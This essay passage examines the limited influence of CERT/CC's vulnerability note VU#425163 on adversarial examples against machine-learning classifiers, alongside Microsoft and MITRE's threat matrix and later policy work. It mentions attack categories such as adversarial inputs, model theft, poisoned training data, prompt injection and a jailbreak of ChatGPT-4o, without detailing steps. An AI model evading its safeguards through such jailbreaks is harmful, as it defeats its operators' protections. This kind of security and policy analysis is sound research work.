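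The note came out eight days after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, when many security teams were busy helping entire companies work from home. They also had more urgent flaws to deal with. Dormann had published his note on Windows file sharing about a week earlier, and within days CERT/CC published another on flaws in how Windows reads fonts, which could let an attacker run programs on the machine.

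Even in a quiet month, though, the note would probably have drawn little response. It gave administrators nothing to install, machine-learning researchers nothing new, and journalists no victim, new attack or company to call for comment. The MD5 note of 2008, by contrast, followed a dramatic new attack.

### Microsoft's citation

The clearest public response came seven months later, in October 2020, when Microsoft announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of methods for attacking machine-learning systems. Microsoft built it with MITRE and contributors including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The catalogue was for security analysts, who generally considered the risk to such systems "a futuristic concern", according to a Microsoft survey.

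Microsoft disagreed, because attacks were "now on the uptick". Its two examples from 2020 were the first CVE ID for a machine-learning component in a commercial system and CERT/CC's note.

The note describes experiments, most of them from earlier years, and a CVE ID records that somebody found a flaw, so neither example is an attack. Microsoft didn't say which CVE ID it meant, but it was probably the one for Proofpoint's email filter. The two examples show that the flaws already existed in products and that security institutions had begun to record them. But an analyst could accept this and still think that criminals wouldn't bother to exploit such flaws for years.

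Microsoft had other evidence, but it was vague. The company reported "a notable increase in attacks on commercial ML systems" over four years, without giving a number. It also quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The forecast gave no total, so it would be correct even if there were only ten attacks and three used those methods, which would give analysts little reason to worry.

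VU#425163 was the first vulnerability note about machine learning in general, but CERT/CC had published one on Cylance's machine-learning antivirus products the year before. Microsoft's description of VU#425163 as "the first vuln note" on the subject therefore also needs some qualification.

The post also makes the note sound broader than it is. Microsoft wrote that the note drew attention to misclassification attacks "assaulting the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of ML systems". The note covers only altered inputs that produce a wrong label, which Kumar and colleagues class as a failure of integrity. Availability arguably fits too, since Spring and colleagues counted a crashed Tesla as a loss of availability. Confidentiality fits less easily. A wrong label can lead to a leak, as when a stranger fools a phone's face recognition and reads the owner's messages, but the note leaves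 out attacks that extract secrets from a model itself. Someone who knew the note only from Microsoft's post might expect it to cover stolen models and private training data.

Microsoft also had existing ties to CERT/CC. CERT/CC defined the note's scope using a taxonomy from a group centred on Microsoft and Harvard. The SEI, CERT/CC's parent, was one of three research institutions that advised on the matrix, and the post sent readers to the SEI's blog for more. The citation is good evidence that the two organisations were working together, but weaker evidence that the note had reached people outside CERT/CC's existing contacts.

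### What the survey adds

In Microsoft's survey, 25 of 28 organizations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. The respondents included Fortune 500 companies, governments, non-profits and smaller firms.

Microsoft didn't explain in the post how it chose the 28 organisations, and the sample is small. If it had been random, the true share of unprepared organisations would probably lie between about 73% and 96%. The exact figure therefore doesn't mean much, but a well-prepared majority is unlikely unless the sample was very unrepresentative.

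The three other businesses, which felt well equipped, may be more worrying. Nobody had the right tools against altered inputs in 2020, because even the best-defended networks often failed under attack. These businesses may have been thinking of other threats, or may not have known about this one.

Microsoft's survey supports CERT/CC's decision to publish the note, since it shows there was an audience that wanted help. It can't show whether the note helped, because Microsoft reported no survey question about the note.

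### The confusion that Spring and colleagues expected

No machine-learning researcher seems to have published a considered response to the note. Instead, there is a prediction by Spring and colleagues that a CVE ID would confuse the people who had discovered the flaw.

That prediction was never tested, because VU#425163 never got a CVE ID. Spring and colleagues wrote their workshop paper after the note came out, and three of them had helped write the note. If machine-learning researchers had sent complaints or puzzled questions in the months after publication, the paper would have been the natural place to mention them, but it contains only the prediction. The researchers may have been confused in private, or seen the note and not cared, but most had probably never seen it.

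Spring and colleagues expected a worse reaction to CVE IDs for trained models. A researcher who releases a model might see the ID as a mark against the work and stop releasing models and code. The ID might also seem pointless, because nobody could tell the researcher which lines of code to change, and assigning it could "erode rather than build trust".

This worry seems more realistic than the one about confusion, because a released model usually has a research group's name on it, while nobody's reputation depends on gradient descent. CERT/CC avoided offending anybody by blaming an algorithm, but that is also one reason nobody felt obliged to answer.

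Some machine-learning researchers would probably have welcomed the interest from security researchers. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, had complained that papers on defenses against adversarial examples mostly considered toy games unrelated to specific security concerns. The 2024 proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee shows that the idea of reporting flaws in models made sense to some people, even if the note itself had no visible influence.

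### An identifier as a shared object

Spring and colleagues wanted a "boundary object" for their trading zone between the two groups, something both groups recognise and can use, even if they use it differently. According to earlier work they cite, MITRE produces identifiers such as CVE IDs partly for this purpose.

For ordinary software, a CVE ID lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw, even if they agree on little else. The researcher who found the flaw puts the ID on a conference slide, the vendor puts it in the release notes for the patch, and the administrator types it into a scanner.

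Machine-learning and security researchers need help of this kind because they use the same words for different things. The workshop paper's best example is "threat model". In machine-learning research, it is an assumption the researcher states, such as that the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255. In security operations, it is the result of an investigation into what attackers can do or have done. An analyst may therefore reasonably expect the 8/255 limit to be based on a particular attacker, when the researcher has none in mind.

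According to Spring and colleagues, most efforts to close the gap between researchers and system owners had involved teaching the owners the researchers' vocabulary. They thought that assigning CVE IDs would start to teach the researchers the vocabulary of security operations.

VU#425163 may have served as a shared reference for security staff and machine-learning researchers, since it has a number and contains material familiar to both groups. It has the usual fields of a vulnerability note, along with a formula in machine-learning notation and references to machine-learning papers.

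Security teams have little use for a VU# number with no associated CVE ID, and machine-learning researchers can't do much with it either. To compare two defences, researchers need to know the image dataset, how changes to the images are measured, and the value of ε, the largest change allowed. The note specifies none of these. RobustBench fixes all three, so it is far more useful to them. A CVE ID is useful because it identifies one flaw, but VU#425163 covers something closer to a field of research, so readers would learn almost nothing from a paper that claimed to "defend against VU#425163".

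A CVE ID for the same flaw would have attracted more attention from security teams than the VU# number, which has had almost no practical effect. But Spring and colleagues noted that a CVE ID could also have "no operational impact", because nobody would find it on a real system if scanners couldn't detect the affected algorithm.

Microsoft and MITRE's matrix was a better design for the same purpose. The two organisations arranged it like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods intruders use on ordinary computer networks, because analysts already knew that format. They filled it with attacks they had checked against working commercial systems, and took advice from university researchers in Toronto and Cardiff. Each entry describes one technique, which analysts can look for and researchers can add to.

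The matrix also puts adversarial examples in a more realistic setting. Microsoft had found that attackers who steal a model usually do so to work out how to evade the original, and that they combine these methods with ordinary ones such as phishing. The Proofpoint flaw fits that pattern. CERT/CC mentions in the note that information about the model helps an attacker, but doesn't describe an attack as a series of steps that a defender could interrupt.

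MITRE still maintains the matrix, now under the name ATLAS, while the text of VU#425163 has not changed since June 2020. A catalogue that people can extend is more likely to stay useful than a single page, though MITRE's continued maintenance doesn't prove that the matrix changed what analysts do.

Spring and colleagues, who wrote the note, didn't rely on it for long either. In April 2021 they presented their question, what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs, at Hot Topics in the Science of Security, a research meeting. Their slides go through the six parts of vulnerability management, from discovery to response, separately for algorithms and trained models. None of the slides mentions VU#425163. By then they were using the hypothetical CVE ID to start discussion instead.

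### Who took up the question

Later writers took up the question behind the note more than the note itself. In a 2021 Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto argued that applying existing vulnerability disclosure and management policies to machine learning would make people more aware of its weaknesses in real settings. Spring and colleagues had hoped CVE IDs would have a similar effect, though Dempsey and Grotto approached it as a matter of policy. Their paper is also broader than VU#425163, covering poisoned data, copied models and ordinary software bugs.

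The resemblance doesn't prove that the note influenced them, since Microsoft and others were making similar arguments at the time. The people involved came together in July 2022, when Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme held a workshop on how vulnerabilities in AI relate to those in traditional software. According to the workshop report (CSET, 2023), the topics included how far standard cybersecurity processes can handle AI vulnerabilities, and what prevents people from sharing accurate information about them. Spring and colleagues had raised both problems in 2020. Spring and Dempsey were among the report's authors and discussed the subject on a podcast the same year.

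The note's limited influence probably came through its authors. Spring took the argument from CERT/CC to an academic workshop and then to a policy report, and he also commented on a draft of Lohn and Hoffman's brief. Counting citations of VU#425163 would miss most of this. But the circle seems fairly small, since Microsoft, the SEI, CSET and Stanford appear repeatedly and the machine-learning researchers who invent new attacks hardly appear.

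These researchers also remained unsure how much the problem mattered. Microsoft had presented the note as a sign that the danger had arrived. Two years later, CSET wrote in the summary of Lohn and Hoffman's brief that it was still "too early to know" whether machine-learning flaws would have as much impact as ordinary software flaws.

Since then the discussion has moved towards language models and prompt injection, as in the CVE Program's AI working group. A language model trained by gradient descent chooses each piece of text from a fixed list, so it is arguably a classifier in the note's sense. But CERT/CC wrote about pictures, sound and cars, and a small ε means little when the attacker can type anything. The note's only help with prompt injection is its general advice about defence in depth.

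CERT/CC seems to have gone back to writing about named products and services when it covers AI. In January 2025 it published a note on "Time Bandit", a way around ChatGPT-4o's security restrictions. In that case CERT/CC had a vendor to contact, OpenAI, which could change the service for all its users.
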